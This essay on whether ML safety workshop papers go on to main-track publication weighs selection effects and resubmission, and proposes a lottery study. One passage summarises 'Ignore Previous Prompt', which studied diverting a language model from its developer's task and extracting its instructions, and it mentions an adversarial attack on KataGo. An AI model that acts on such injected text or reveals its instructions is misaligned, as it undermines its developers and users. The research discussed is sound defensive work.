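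At least one of the 20 papers, the Go paper, is confirmed as a main-track publication. This count can't serve as a rate because it doesn't show what happened to the other 19. Even a complete history of all 20 would give only a rough rate. If 12 had reached a main track, for instance, the observed rate would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 per cent. That interval also assumes a random sample, which these papers are not.

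### Why prizewinners overstate the rate

Fifteen of the 20 papers won awards or honourable mentions. Workshop judges and main-track reviewers both look for originality and sound technical work, so a paper that impresses one group is more likely to impress the other.

Suppose that 40 of a workshop's 100 papers are strong and have a 70 per cent chance of later publication, while the other 60 have a 20 per cent chance. On average, 28 of the strong papers and 12 of the others would be published, or 40 per cent overall. If all ten prizes went to strong papers, about 70 per cent of the winners would be published. A reader who judged the workshop by its winners would overestimate its publication rate by about 30 percentage points.

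Winners may also try harder. An award tells authors that other people like the paper, which is a reason to submit it again after a rejection. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance and the attempts are independent, an author who tries three times has a better than even chance of success:

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

Resubmitting a paper can thus more than double its chances of acceptance. The attempts aren't fully independent, since a weak paper tends to stay weak, but luck plays a large part in conference reviewing. *Position* (2025), which argues that conferences should create a track for refutations and critiques, describes a paper that won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025. That paper's senior author said publicly that NeurIPS had rejected it the year before, and that its key contributions had not changed significantly in between.

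A fair count would include every accepted paper, not only the winners, and follow each one for the same length of time. Two years would allow several attempts at publication, but would be too short for Jagielski's 2020 paper, and the two-year period for the 2026 workshops will not end until 2028.

### Would the papers have come out anyway?

The Go paper is an apparent success for the ML Safety Workshop. A safety group presented an early result there, and months later a much stronger version reached thousands of machine learning researchers. The group also took the paper to that year's NeurIPS workshop on deep reinforcement learning, so if a workshop helped, it is unclear which one. In the version for the deep reinforcement learning workshop, Wang and colleagues report winning over 80 per cent of games against the nearly superhuman KataGo, up from over 50 per cent in the version of 1 November.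 They were evidently improving the attack quickly around the time of the workshops, and probably didn't need encouragement from either one to continue.

Stuart Russell and Sergey Levine, both professors with long records in machine learning, were among the ten authors. A team with that experience knows how to get a paper into ICML. The workshop may have mattered more to a doctoral student with nobody to ask for advice, but if that student's paper never reached a main track, a count of publications would not show the benefit.

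Researchers would learn more by comparing papers just above and just below the cut-off, which reviewers thought almost equally good. They would have to leave out any paper already under review elsewhere, or at least analyse those papers separately. Comparing all accepted workshop papers with all rejected ones wouldn't solve the problem, because the accepted papers were better to begin with.

It would be better still for a workshop that accepts some papers only as virtual posters, as the Seoul one did, to fill the last 50 places in the hall by lottery from 100 borderline papers. If the two groups later differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would be an effect of presenting in person. This would not measure the effect of acceptance, since both groups would be accepted, but it would include any effect of the in-person conversations, which are most of the conversations at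 a workshop.

One workshop would be too small for this. If it had 50 papers in each group, and 40 per cent of those presented in the hall were published within two years compared with 30 per cent of the virtual ones, the difference would be 20 papers against 15, which chance could easily produce. Researchers would need about 350 papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point gap by the usual statistical standard. Several workshops would have to run the same lottery and pool the results. That is feasible at a conference with 40 or more workshops, but the organizers would have to agree on it before they knew which papers they had.

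Even a clear result would only cover publication. To find out whether a workshop improved the papers, the researchers could ask experts to compare the workshop and conference versions without telling them which authors had presented in person.

### Papers that stay at the workshop

Publication is an unreliable sign of influence. NeurIPS 2014 rejected the paper on knowledge distillation, a method of training a small model to imitate a large one. *Position* counts that paper among the field's seminal works. Cortes and Lawrence found that some papers rejected that year had hundreds or even thousands of citations.

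*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) is an AI safety paper that seems not to have been published in a conference or journal after its workshop. The preprint has only one version, and the only venue it lists is the ML Safety Workshop. Perez and Ribeiro posted it on 17 November 2022, 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They studied two ways a user can attack a product built on a language model: diverting the model from the task its developer set, and getting it to reveal its instructions. They wrote that few studies had examined such attacks, although companies were already using GPT-3 in products for the public.

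Both problems soon became standard subjects, and in 2024 *AgentDojo* tested for the first and the SaTML contest for the second. Researchers would have taken up the subject without Perez and Ribeiro's paper, because many people tried to divert ChatGPT from its instructions once it was public. But the paper does show that a workshop can accept an important topic before a main track takes it up.

The paper may have gone no further because its authors work at AE Studio, which builds software for clients and whose staff don't need conference papers to get their next job. Jagielski gives this as one reason why authors stop at a workshop. The company also used the award in an essay that explains the attacks and advertises its services.

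AE Studio is more likely to have been new to AI safety than the Oxford group, one of whose members had already written about alignment. In the same essay, AE Studio says that its mission now includes paying attention to existential risk from AI and perhaps contributing to neglected ways of reducing it. But in the paper's abstract, AE Studio calls its software a "prosaic alignment framework", a term from the safety community, so the authors had probably read some of that community's work before they submitted.

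Some workshop papers reach readers through other channels. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research, summarized Kosoy's paper and Clark and Hadfield's paper from the 2019 workshop. Its readers were mostly people already interested in alignment, so the summaries spread the papers mainly within the safety community.

Citations would be a better measure of influence than publication, but they are hard to assign to a workshop. Jagielski calls the conference version the least controversial one to cite. When a workshop paper goes on to a main track, most of its later citations will therefore go to that version, making the workshop look less influential than it was. A total also doesn't show who cited the papers. A hundred citations from people new to safety would be much better evidence that a workshop had reached people outside the safety community than a thousand from people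 who already went to safety workshops. Researchers could sort the citing authors by whether they had written about safety before, much as Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the terms in their papers.
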